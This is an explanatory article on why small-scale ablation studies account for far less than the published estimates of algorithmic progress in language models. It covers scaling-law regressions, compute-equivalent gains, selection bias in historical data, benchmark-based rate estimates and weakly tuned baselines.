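# Why small-scale ablation gains fall short of measured algorithmic progress in language models

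## The gap between measured progress and the gains that experiments can find

Algorithmic progress in language models is the fall over time in the computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance. The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a statistical model to more than 200 evaluations of past systems and found that the computation needed had halved about every eight months. Over roughly a decade, that rate compounds to a 22,000-fold saving, some of which comes from better training data. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the same saving in experiments. They rebuilt small models with and without well-known innovations of the period, added published estimates for the innovations they could not test, and found a total saving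 of less than 100-fold. The discrepancy matters because many forecasts of AI assume that training efficiency improves smoothly each year, whatever the size of the training run.

### Training compute, loss and scaling laws

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Training on a large body of text adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that the tokens that actually come next receive higher probability. Researchers measure the arithmetic this takes in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common approximation is C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A small model with 10 million parameters, trained on 200 million tokens, therefore needs about 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP.

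Performance here means loss, the average prediction error on text that the developers kept out of training. Its unit is the nat per token, and lower is better. A loss of 5.3 nats corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about 200 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3 to choosing among about 20. Loss never reaches zero, since nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. What remains above that floor is the reducible loss, and it shrinks with compute in a regular way that researchers call a scaling law:

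L − E = A · C^(−α)

The scaling law is L = E + A·C^(−α), where L is the loss, C the compute, E the floor, A a constant and α the scaling exponent. Gundlach and colleagues fitted an α of 0.093 for a small modern network. At that exponent, doubling the compute cuts the reducible loss, L − E, by only about 6%, and halving it takes about 1,700 times the compute. A modest drop in loss can therefore be equivalent to a very large number of FLOP, which is one reason to express improvements in compute instead of nats.

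The two network designs that matter for this period are the LSTM (long short-term memory network) and the Transformer. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size internal state that summarizes what it has read. Adjustable gates control what is added to and removed from this state, so information from a distant passage can influence a prediction only if the state still contains it. The Transformer, which dates from 2017, instead uses an operation called attention to compute, for each token, a weighted mixture of information taken directly from the earlier tokens. Because this doesn't require processing the positions in sequence, training can process a whole passage in parallel.

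### Compute-equivalent gain and ablation

Suppose method A needs 10^18 FLOP to reach a loss of 3.5, and method B needs only 5 × 10^17. Method B then has a compute-equivalent gain of 2× over method A. Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by the gain over some reference method. With method A as the reference, a developer who uses 10^18 FLOP with method B has 2 × 10^18 FLOP of effective compute.

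Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed measuring the old and new methods' performance at the same compute budget C, estimating the larger budget C′ at which the old method would match the new one, and calculating the gain as C′ divided by C. They wanted a common unit for techniques that developers apply after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use a web browser, because every benchmark has its own units. They also pointed out that the result depends on the family of models used for comparison, and that gains from a technique may interact with gains from scale. If the new method's advantage changes with the budget, a reported gain of "2×" is incomplete without the amount of compute at which it was measured.

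To measure such a gain with an ablation, the experimenter takes a modern model, removes one component or swaps it for its predecessor, retrains the model, and compares the compute each version needs to reach a chosen loss. If the altered model needs 1.5 times as many FLOP, the component has a gain of 1.5×. Gundlach and colleagues ran their ablations on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and compared versions at a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all the altered models could reach.

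### Why gains multiply, and what a share of them means

If one change cuts the compute requirement in half and another cuts the remainder to a third, a model with both changes needs a sixth of the original compute, so the combined gain is 6×. The total gain from a list of innovations is therefore the product of their individual gains. This is equivalent to adding their logarithms, which makes doublings a convenient unit. A 2× gain is one doubling, 8× is three, and 22,000× is a little over fourteen.

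When gains multiply, an innovation's percentage share depends on how it is calculated. Ho and colleagues put the Transformer's gain at about 7× and described this as roughly 20% of all algorithmic gains over nine years. They divided the logarithm of 7 by the logarithm of 20,000, the total gain. Dividing the numbers themselves gives 0.035%. Removing the Transformer lowers the total from 20,000× to under 3,000×, a loss of 86%. All three figures are arithmetically correct, but only the logarithmic shares of the different innovations add up to 100%, so the literature mostly reports those. A claim that some innovation accounts for "most" of the progress should therefore be understood as most of the doublings.

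### The arithmetic of the gap

In the small-scale account of Gundlach and colleagues, four factors multiply to about 76×. The last column of the table converts each into doublings.

| Source of gain | Gain | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Tested innovations, from LSTM to modern Transformer | 7.9× | 3.0 |
| Mixture of experts | 2× | 1.0 |
| Training data | 3× | 1.6 |
| Tokenizers | 1.6× | 0.7 |
| Small-scale account | 75.8× | 6.2 |
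| Headline estimate | 22,000× | 14.4 |
| Left over | about 290× | 8.2 |

The 7.9× gain comes from comparing a complete modern Transformer with an LSTM at a loss that Transformers reach with about 10^15 FLOP. It therefore already includes the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, so omitting that switch does not explain the missing factor.

The other three factors come from published work. A mixture of experts is a network divided into sub-networks, only a few of which are active for any given token. Earlier comparisons suggest that it saves at most about half the training compute. The factor for data is based on a large comparison in which most of the older web datasets were within 3× of one another in efficiency. The factor for tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, is based on a finding that a poor tokenizer can raise training compute by 68%.

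This total is a fairly generous count of what small-scale evidence supports. Gundlach's team regard the figures for data and tokenizers as highly uncertain and leave both out of their main reconstruction. Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), doubts the tokenizer figure. He thinks the 68% reflects an extreme case, in which a tokenizer built from English text alone is applied to many languages, whereas a real tokenizer from 2019 and a recent one differ by 0 to 15% in how far they compress text. Without the two uncertain factors, the total falls to about 16×, and the gap widens from 290× to nearly 1,400×.

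The headline figure of 22,000× is also uncertain. Ho and colleagues call it a naive extrapolation of their yearly rate, and they never directly observed a saving of even 10,000× in their data. They state it for 2014 to 2023, because the earliest model in their dataset with known training compute dates from 2014. Later papers give the period as 2012 to 2023, the span of the whole dataset, but halving the compute needed every eight months for eleven full years would compound to a saving of about 93,000×.

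The identified gains account for 43% of the doublings in the headline estimate, but only about a third of one percent of the factor itself. Either way, eight doublings remain unexplained.

Two other studies also found a shortfall. Patel and Han, in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), trained small models on public recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, with budgets of up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten relatively easy benchmarks. The recipes and data together improved efficiency by 1.57× a year, compared with about 3× in Ho and colleagues' estimate. Over six years, these rates compound to about 15× and 730×. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, found a similar rate of about 1.6× a year in the records of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible with the data and model size fixed. Neither result replicates the first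 comparison exactly, since Patel and Han used benchmark scores instead of loss and the contest began only in 2024. But both make it less likely that one team's choice of baseline produced the whole discrepancy.

Anson Ho, the first author of the headline study, has expressed unease at such rates. In the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, he compared GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, with DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released almost six years later. His current best guess for all progress in training methods and data is 10× a year, which would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than GPT-2. He remarks that the two designs do not look different enough to explain a gain that large.

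### The puzzle as an argument

The two estimates differ by a factor of 290, but they contradict each other only under several assumptions, most of which usually go unstated. These assumptions can be written as five premises.

Premise 1: The headline estimate is unbiased. The compute needed to reach a given performance really did fall by about 22,000×.

Premise 2: The list of innovations is nearly complete. Nothing of great value is missing from the small-scale account.

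Premise 3: Separate gains multiply. An innovation worth 2× and another worth 3× are worth 6× together.

Premise 4: A gain measured on a small model holds on a large one.

Premise 5: Both sides measure the same performance and treat training data alike.

Conclusion: The small-scale account should come to about 22,000×.

Since the gains multiply to about 76×, at least one premise must be false. One false premise is enough to resolve the contradiction, but correcting it closes the gap only if the error is large enough. Corrections multiply just as the gains do, so two independent errors of 17× each would close nearly all of the gap, though neither would look dramatic alone.

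If the other four premises were true, Premise 1 could account for the whole gap only if the real halving time were about eighteen months instead of eight. That would mean six doublings over the period instead of the fourteen implied by the headline rate. Eighteen months is outside the 95% interval that Ho and colleagues report, which is around 5 to 14 months. However, that interval reflects noise in the data under their statistical model and would not account for bias in the historical record.

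If Premise 2 is wrong, many useful inventions must have been overlooked. Closing the gap would take about fourteen more at 1.5× each, and most of the components in the ablations achieved less than 2×. Readers of Byrnes's post listed more than a dozen techniques that the ablations had left out, many of them from recent DeepSeek and Kimi models. The researchers replied that important items on such lists, including newer optimizers and methods for handling long texts, fall outside the period in question, which ends in the first half of 2023.

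Premise 3 is different because the most natural way for it to fail would widen the gap. If innovations overlap, so that they provide some of the same benefit, their combined gain is smaller than the product of their separate gains, and the true small-scale total would be below 76×. Only innovations that strengthen one another could help close the gap. The premise applies to the three published factors, which are simply multiplied into the total. It doesn't affect the 7.9×, which comes from comparing two complete models.

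Premise 4 goes furthest beyond its evidence. The 7.9× figure comes from training runs of about 10^15 FLOP, while the budget that Gundlach and colleagues take as typical of notable models in 2023 is 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about ten million times larger. The definition of a compute-equivalent gain does not require it to stay constant over such a range. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) gives the hypothetical case of a method worth 2× at 10^15 FLOP and 1,000× at 10^25. Ho and colleagues had already warned that recent innovations might bring little or no benefit in models much smaller than today's. The account also mixes scales, because its factor for data comes from a comparison at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP.

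Premise 5 concerns what the measured progress and the ablation gains each include. Ho and colleagues compared models trained on many different datasets by their loss on standard collections of text, chiefly from Wikipedia. Their method cannot separate better data from better use of the same data, so the 22,000× includes both. The ablations hold the training text constant and measure loss on held-out text from the same web collection. This design excludes progress in data, so the account has to include it separately, as a single factor of 3× taken from other researchers' work.

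## How the yearly rate of progress is estimated from past models

Ho and colleagues estimated the headline rate of progress with a regression. They collected published results, fitted an equation that relates a model's loss to its size, training data and publication date, and took the effect of the date as the measure of progress. Nobody has measured the rate directly by scaling up the methods of 2014 until they matched a model from 2023.

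### Earlier estimates for image recognition

The first two studies examined image recognition. Hernandez and Brown (2020) reimplemented open-source image classifiers and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading system of 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 15 or 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted a scaling law with a time trend to vision models and estimated that required compute halved every nine months. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a forecasting tool that draws on their result, lists this rate as 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or about 2.5×, with an 80% interval of roughly 1.8× to 6×.

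Over seven years, 2.5× a year compounds to about 600×, far more than 44×. The two studies looked at different models and performance levels, so their estimates don't directly contradict each other. Still, retraining old systems gave the smaller number in vision too.

### The language model dataset

Ho and colleagues gathered data on more than 400 language models from some 200 papers and evaluated 25 models themselves. They used three standard test texts: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which come from Wikipedia and share the same test passages, and Penn Treebank, an older collection. The usual score on these texts is perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss.

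The regression required each model's perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and training set size, which were known for about 231 models. Some papers report a whole family of models (14 in the case of Meta's OPT), so for the main analysis the team kept at most three from each paper to avoid counting near-copies as independent evidence.

The models span 2012 to 2023 and more than eight orders of magnitude of compute, but data are sparse before 2017, and about 80% of the models with known compute lie between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. The ablation comparison that produced the 7.9× gain was run at about 10^15 FLOP, roughly 1/400 of the low end of that range.

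### The equation and the halving time

The scaling law in the previous section treated compute as a single quantity. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in the work that produced DeepMind's Chinchilla model, split it into model size and data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

As before, N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the floor. The second term is the error from the network's limited size, and the third is the error from limited training text. If N stays small, the second term keeps the loss high however much data the developer adds.

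Progress enters through the idea that a better method makes a model behave as though it had more parameters and more data than it really has. With t as the number of years since some reference date:

N_eff = N · e^(g·t)

D_eff = D · e^(h·t)

The rates g and h say how fast effective parameters and effective data grow. Substituting these into the scaling law, and leaving out E, gives the equation that Ho and colleagues fitted:

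L = (A/N^α) · e^(−p·t) + (B/D^β) · e^(−q·t), where p = α·g and q = β·h

They left out E because their data estimate it poorly. A and B take separate values for each test text, while the other coefficients are common to all three. The regression supplies α, β, p and q, and division recovers the growth rates: g = p/α and h = q/β. Since compute is roughly 6ND, the two growth rates add up, and the time in which the compute requirement halves is:

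T = ln 2 / (p/α + q/β)

The published fit gives α = 0.068 and p = 0.004 for parameters, so effective parameters grow by only about 6% a year. For data, it gives β = 0.040 and q = 0.036, a growth rate of 0.90 a year. The two rates sum to 0.96, which gives a doubling time of ln 2 / 0.96 = 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. The reported figure of 8.4 months is the median over 100 refits, each on a random resample of the data.

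Almost all the progress in this example is in the use of data, but the split between data and parameters is unreliable. Neither p nor q differs significantly from zero at the 5% level. When one is high in a resample, the other tends to be low, so only their combined effect is reasonably stable. Anson Ho later wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gain from data to parameters.

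Dividing by α and β converts a modest improvement in loss into a large saving in compute. According to the fit, doubling the training data shrinks the data term by 2.7%, while a year of progress shrinks it by 3.5%, so a year is worth about 1.3 doublings of data. This ratio depends heavily on β, which determines the effect of doubling the data and has a 95% interval of 0.023 to 0.062. If q stays at 0.036, the halving time for data is 5 months at the low end of that interval and 14 months at the high end. Underestimating how much scaling helps leads to overestimating how fast methods have improved, because the same drop in loss then looks equivalent to more compute.

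### Choosing among ways to write the equation

The equation above is one of 15 that Ho and colleagues tried, each with six strengths of regularisation (a penalty on large coefficients), for 90 variants in all. Some included progress only in the parameter term or only in the data term. Others estimated a separate rate of progress for each test text, and a few allowed the scaling exponents to change, which is relevant to the later discussion of scale-dependent gains.

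The team chose between versions of the equation using leave-one-out cross-validation, which fits the equation on every model except one, predicts the missing model's loss, and repeats this for each model. The preferred version had a mean squared error of 0.0486 and explained about 91% of the variance in the held-out results. A version with a separate rate for each text had an error of 0.0485, but it needed two more coefficients and didn't yield a single rate.

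Versions with no progress over time had errors of at least 0.063, so adding the date removes nearly a quarter of the prediction error. This is good evidence that later models did better than their size and data would predict, but much weaker evidence for any particular explanation of how. A version with progress only in data had an error of 0.0487, and one with progress only in parameters had an error of 0.0493, both practically the same as the best version's.

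One simple version failed badly. It used total compute instead of separate terms for parameters and data, and its error was about 0.72. It would treat a one-parameter network trained on 10^24 tokens as equal to a trillion-parameter network trained on a trillion tokens. Real models are less extreme, but their ratio of parameters to training data still varies by more than five orders of magnitude across the dataset. The compute-only version also produced halving times of one to five months, which the team rejected as implausible.

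### How certain the eight months are

The preferred equation gives a median of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3. Pooling the ten best variants gives 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6.

Most of the checks that Ho and colleagues ran left the median close to eight months. Adding the floor E back in gives 8.8 months, allowing for correlation between models from the same paper gives 8.1, and adjusting for vocabulary size gives 8.0. The definition of training data made more difference. The main fit counts each dataset once, even if developers trained a model on it several times. Counting the tokens again on each pass gives 3.5 months when excluding models with an unknown number of passes, and 9.1 months when assuming a single pass for those models.

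The team also tried a more direct method that doesn't use the equation. They took the loss of a known model and looked at how much compute later models used to reach about the same loss. The compute needed halved every 14.9 months for Megatron-LM's loss, every 5.9 months for GPT-2's and every 6.9 months for Gopher's. Each figure is based on only a few models, and the choice of reference model changes the result by a factor of up to about 2.5.

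After publication, the researcher Parker Whitfill found a bug in the code. Epoch AI says that fixing it changed the numbers little. Using updated data, Epoch still reports a central estimate of 3× a year, but the 95% interval has widened from about 1.8–6.3× to 1.5–64×. The halving time could therefore be anywhere from 2 to about 20 months. Whitfill has also argued that the method is biased because it assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods on a given date.

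### From a yearly rate to 22,000×

If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, effective compute doubles 1.5 times a year. That is a yearly gain of 2.83×, which most authors round to 3×. A gain of 22,000× is 14.4 doublings, which take 9.6 years at that pace. This fits the period Ho and colleagues give, 2014 to 2023, but not the longer period quoted in later papers.

Even for the right period, the estimated growth in effective compute is imprecise. The team's illustration uses the pooled doubling time of 7.8 months, which gives 22,000× growth in 9.4 years. Nine years at a doubling time of 8.4 months gives only about 7,400×, and ten years at 7.8 months gives 43,000×, so the second digit of 22,000 is not meaningful.

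Uncertainty in the yearly rate has a far greater effect, because an error in the rate compounds each year. The table applies different rates to the same 9.6 years.

| Basis of the rate | Halving time | Gain per year | Gain over 9.6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised interval, slow end | 20.5 months | 1.5× | 49× |
| Original interval, slow end | 14.3 months | 1.8× | 270× |
| Preferred equation, median | 8.4 months | 2.7× | 14,000× |
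| Headline rate | 8 months | 2.8× | 22,000× |
| Original interval, fast end | 4.5 months | 6.3× | 52 million× |
| Revised interval, fast end | 2 months | 64× | 2 × 10^17 |

The small-scale account implies a halving time of about eighteen months, which is outside the original interval but just inside the revised one. On the updated data, the regression therefore no longer rules out, at the 95% level, that there is no gap. This doesn't make a small gap likely, because the central estimate hasn't moved and the revised interval also extends much further upward, to implausibly high totals. But the historical record constrains the size of the gap only very loosely, and the "290×" figure is only the distance between two central estimates.

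Compounding also assumes that the rate stayed constant. Ho and colleagues tested this by allowing the rate to change once, trying the start of each year from 2016 to 2020 as the break. The median estimated rate was always higher after the break than before it, but the difference was pronounced only for the 2017 break. They concluded that the test had too little statistical power to detect moderate changes.

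### Newer estimates from benchmark scores

Later studies have mostly replaced loss with scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A single benchmark is useful for only a short time, because models soon get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Their equation for the score of a model on a benchmark is:

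score = σ(a · (S − d))

S is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, a is a slope, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. When capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50%. Because many models were tested on several of the same benchmarks, the researchers could compare an old model with a new one even if the two had no benchmark in common.

They then related capability to training compute C:

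S = k · ln C + b

Here k is the return on extra compute and b is the quality of the method. Models in the same family of Meta's Llama models share a training recipe, so comparing different sizes within a family gives an estimate of k. The average across three families was 0.168. With that k, the values of b calculated for the other models rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. The compute needed to reach the same capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

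This estimate also divides a yearly improvement by the return on compute, and it has the same weakness as the loss-based estimate. The three families contain only 12 models, and k varies from 0.12 to 0.20 among them, so the estimated yearly gain ranges between 4× and 20×. When the researchers estimated k from all models with known compute, they got 0.22 and a gain of 2.7× a year, but they consider this k too high because newer models had better methods as well as more compute. A regression on both compute and date gave 20× a year. All these figures come from the same capability scores.

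*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) estimates how quickly the minimum compute needed to reach a given score fell between 2023 and 2025. The scores are from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. The median reduction across score levels was 16× a year, and a weighted average was 57×. Reductions at individual levels ranged from 2× to 30,000× a year.

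The extreme value, for scores of 45 and above, shows how this method can go wrong. The trend there begins with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with much less estimated compute. Scher acknowledges that algorithms did not improve tenfold in that week. Removing Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, another model that used a lot of compute, lowered his average to 44× and left the median at 16×. His overall estimate for the near future is 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

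Scher says he measures catch-up progress, the rate at which the compute needed to match an existing model's capabilities falls. Developers who are catching up have the advantage of knowing that the goal is achievable, and they can train on text written by the earlier model. Progress at the frontier, the rate at which better methods improve the best models that can be trained with a given amount of compute, may be slower or faster.

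Epoch AI's February 2026 survey of the literature lists a central yearly rate of 3× for a 2025 paper by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. In the same survey, Anson Ho guesses 10×, though he says his guess might change from one day to the next. He also cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in support of a rate of several-fold a year.

| Estimate | Method | Measure of performance | Gain per year | Interval | Post-training |
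|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Regression on size, data and date | Loss on three standard texts | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%, revised) | Excluded |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) | Return on compute within Llama families, then trend over time | Combined scale from 38 benchmarks | 6× | 1× to 50× across families | Partly included |
| Scher (2025) | Least compute for a given score | Average of ten benchmarks | 16× to 57× measured, 20× overall guess | 2× to 200× (80%, for the guess) | Partly included |
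| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | Statistical model | Model capabilities | 3× | 2× to 40× (95%) | Partly included |
| Anson Ho (2026), in Epoch AI's newsletter | Personal judgement | Overall capability | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) | Included |

Post-training is whatever developers do to a model after the main training run, such as training it to follow instructions or to reason at length before it answers. The entries marked "partly included" capture some of its benefits, but there is too little public information on post-training compute to estimate its rate of progress properly. Anthropic's safety policy once included an informal estimate of 3× a year for post-training alone, without supporting reasoning.

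### Why an ablation cannot be compared directly with a benchmark-based rate

If benchmark scores depended only on loss, both measures would give the same compute-equivalent gain. Any two models with equal loss would have equal scores, so a new method would match an old one at the same compute budget on either measure. The S-shaped curve would not change this, because a compute-equivalent gain compares budgets at equal performance and does not depend on the size of the score.

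However, models with equal loss can have quite different scores, partly because of post-training. For example, post-training can greatly improve a model's answers to mathematics questions without any corresponding improvement in predicting ordinary web text. The ablations measured only the prediction of web text, so ablations of that kind could not have shown these gains at any model size.

Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer. Scher compares two Alibaba models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The second came out seven and a half months later, used about a tenth of the training compute and did better on the benchmarks, but it was more expensive to run because it wrote much longer answers. A saving in training compute that comes partly from using more compute to answer is not the same quantity as the saving in an ablation. Longer answers can't explain the whole tenfold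 difference, though, because the two models were already close before post-training, on a somewhat different set of benchmarks.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, also complicates the estimate. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of the earlier model BERT with about 3% of its training compute. This appears to be a gain of more than 30×, but it leaves out the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT could not exist without. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded known distilled models from their main estimate for this reason, while Scher kept them because later developers can use existing models. Developers also tune their models towards popular benchmarks, which raises scores more than general ability.

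The 76× gain that small-scale ablations account for should be compared with the loss-based estimate of progress. A benchmark-based rate of ten times a year, compounded over 9.6 years, would give a gain of about four billion times, some 50 million times larger than 76×. That comparison would exaggerate the gap, because much of the difference would come from things the ablations were never designed to measure. The benchmark-based rate also reflects recent models, for which post-training matters much more than it did in 2014.

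The date in the regression is an imperfect measure of algorithmic progress because it picks up anything that lowered loss on the test texts over the years. Ho and colleagues did not control for context length, the amount of preceding text that a model can use when it makes a prediction. They roughly calculate that longer contexts could have reduced loss each year by 10 to 60% as much as algorithmic progress did. Changes in training text can also lower loss. In one reimplementation of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text, with the total amount of data fixed, cut perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. At the fitted pace of about 10% a year, that reduction equals nearly four years of progress. Ho and colleagues expect such jumps to affect only a small number of models in their dataset.

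## Selection bias and weak baselines in the historical record

The regression behind the headline rate assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods on any given date. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that the estimated rate can be badly wrong if this assumption fails, because laboratories choose how much data and compute to use, and those with better methods may choose differently.

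### How the bias arises

Whitfill simplifies the problem by ignoring the loss floor and assuming very large models, which leaves only the data term of the equation. Taking logarithms gives:

ln L = ln B − β·ln D − q·t − β·ε

As before, D is the number of training tokens, t is the date, and q = β·h, where h is the true yearly growth rate of effective data. The new term, ε, is how far a laboratory's methods are ahead of or behind the average for their date. A laboratory with ε = ln 2 gets as much from its data as an average one would from twice as much. Nobody observes ε, so the regression omits it.

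The omission is harmless if ε is unrelated to the amount of data. Suppose instead that, among models of the same date, ε changes by λ for each unit of ln D, and that training sets grow at a rate w per year. In a large sample, the regression then gives:

β̂ = β · (1 + λ)

q̂ = q − β·λ·w

ĥ = q̂/β̂ = (h − λ·w) / (1 + λ)

If laboratories with better methods use less data, λ is negative. Extra data then appears less useful than it is, which makes β̂ too small. The growth of training sets also explains too little of the fall in loss over the years, so q̂ is too large. Both errors make progress look faster than it was. If better methods go with more data, λ is positive and the estimate is too slow. (The result requires λ to be above −1. Below that, models with more data would have higher losses.)

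An invented example shows the effect. With methods held fixed, ten times as much data lowers the loss by 10%. Lab X's methods are worth 3.2 times as much data as lab Y's, but Y trains on ten times as much data as X. Between the two dates, both labs make their methods ten times more efficient and keep their training sets the same size.

| Laboratory | Date | Training tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
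| X | Early | 1 billion | 3.79 |
| Y | Early | 10 billion | 3.60 |
| X | Late | 1 billion | 3.42 |
| Y | Late | 10 billion | 3.24 |

At each date, the model with ten times more data has a loss only 5% lower, because X's better methods offset half the benefit of the extra data. Between the dates, the loss falls by 10% at the same amount of data. A regression on these four models would treat that 10% as equivalent to two tenfold increases in data, a 100× gain, when the true gain is 10×. If Y had the better methods instead, the estimate would be only 4.6×.

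Whitfill gives plausible reasons for λ to be positive or negative. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, which would make λ positive. But a company whose methods already give it the leading model has less need to pay for a larger training run, which would make λ negative. The way Ho and colleagues gathered their data may also favour a negative sign. They preferred models with the lowest perplexity in their category when a paper included many. Researchers are also more likely to publish a small model if its methods are unusually good, while a very large model is worth publishing for its size alone.

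To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill ran simulations with the actual dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' data, a true progress rate of 45% a year, and random differences between laboratories. The regression estimated progress at 16.5% a year when the correlation between method quality and data was 0.5, and at 93% when it was −0.5. These estimates depend on how much laboratories differ, which Whitfill had to assume, and he warns against taking the exact sizes seriously.

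The simulated results also determine w, because they fit the formula above only if training sets in the data grew at a rate of about 0.95 a year (2.6-fold annually). The two correlations then correspond to λ values of about 0.25 and −0.25.

The bias is worse when models of the same date have similar amounts of data, because a given covariance between data and method quality then produces a larger λ. A researcher in *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, an online discussion of such estimates, says that more models with unusual amounts of compute and data for their year would help substantially. Few such models exist, partly because techniques for large models often do worse than older techniques at small scale.

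### Why the ninefold correction is too large

Whitfill's correction, the largest in circulation, replaces the β of about 0.04 from Ho and colleagues' regression with a β of about 0.37 from controlled experiments. In those experiments, one team varies the data and keeps the methods fixed. Since the rate of progress is q/β, the larger β makes estimated progress about nine times slower. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument and says the two values could differ for many reasons besides selection.

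This correction changes only the denominator, although Whitfill's appendix shows that selection also biases q. If selection alone had reduced β from 0.37 to 0.04, λ would be −0.89. With w at 0.95 and an estimated h of 0.90, the formula would then give a true rate of −0.75 a year, which would mean that methods lost about half their efficiency every year. That is absurd, so something other than selection must account for most of the difference between the exponents.

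Ho and colleagues suggest that the range of their data is responsible. Most of their models used amounts of compute at which scaling laws with quite different exponents have similar slopes, so the regression can't easily distinguish between them. The missing floor could also matter, because an exponent of 0.37 describes only the reducible loss, and an equation for the whole loss needs a smaller exponent. Ho and colleagues give this second explanation little weight because they got very similar exponents when they added a floor, although they couldn't estimate the floor well from their data.

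A ninefold slower rate would also be too slow to resolve the puzzle, because it would reduce the total gain from 22,000× to about 3×, far below the 76× of the small-scale account. Gundlach and colleagues describe the possible correction as about an order of magnitude in "estimated progress", which could mean a total of about 2,200×. That total would require only a 23% reduction in the yearly rate.

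### Differences between models of the same date

Selection bias requires laboratories to differ in the quality of their methods, and recent evidence suggests that they differ a great deal. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, release period and developer. Dividing the effect of developer or release period on the score by the effect of a tenfold increase in compute converts it into a compute factor.

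By this measure, the most efficient developers needed about 61 times less compute than the small developers used as the baseline. DeepSeek's advantage over the same baseline was only 2.3×. Efficiency also varied widely among models from the same developer. After removing the average effects of developer and period, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times more effectively than one at the 10th. At the headline rate, that gap equals about three and a half years of progress.

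The 41× variation reflects task specialisation, fine-tuning and errors in the compute figures, some of which are outsiders' estimates for proprietary models, as well as differences in training methods. The spread in loss on ordinary text may well be smaller, but even a fraction of the 41× variation would contradict the assumption that all models from the same date are equally efficient.

The size of the spread in efficiency also makes Whitfill's simulation look less arbitrary. Training compute in the same data varies 1,321-fold between the 5th and 95th percentiles. If efficiency and compute are both distributed in a rough bell shape on a logarithmic scale, the spread in efficiency on that scale is about two-thirds of the spread in compute. A correlation of −0.4 between efficiency and compute would then give a λ of about −0.27, close to the value that doubled the apparent rate in the simulation.

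It is much less clear whether the correlation is negative. Mertens and colleagues found that developers of larger models tended to be less efficient, but the relationship was not statistically significant. Their model-level differences aren't evidence either way, because a least-squares regression makes its residuals uncorrelated with compute by construction.

Their results do show how much the estimated rate of progress depends on the estimated benefit of compute. The last column below gives the efficiency gain common to all developers between the first period (ending in September 2023) and the last (starting in July 2024). It is calculated by applying their conversion to the coefficients they report for different samples.

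| Sample | Models | Effect of 10× compute | Effect of later period | Implied progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 809 | 0.789 | 0.692 | 7.5× |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.885 | 0.307 | 2.2× |
| Major developers, less compute | 61 | 1.096 | 0.257 | 1.7× |
| Major developers, more compute | 61 | 0.467 | 0.799 | 51× |

The two middle estimates are not statistically distinguishable from no progress, and the smallest samples are noisy. But the 51× figure comes largely from a low compute coefficient. With the full-sample coefficient, the same period effect would imply only 10×.

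### Weak baselines

An old method can also look worse than it is when researchers choose its hyperparameters poorly. These are training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model's parameters. Researchers usually tune hyperparameters more carefully for their own new design than for the older one they compare it with, so part of the apparent improvement comes from the extra tuning.

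*On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) tuned LSTMs and two newer designs with the same automated search. The newer designs were the recurrent highway network and NAS, which was itself found by an automated search over thousands of candidate designs. On Penn Treebank, the published perplexities were 65.4 for the highway network and 64.0 for NAS, against 78.4 for a 2014 LSTM of about the same size. After tuning, the LSTM reached 58.3, ahead of NAS at 59.7 and the highway network at 62.2. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (Merity, Keskar and Socher, 2017) also beat more complex designs with a standard LSTM.

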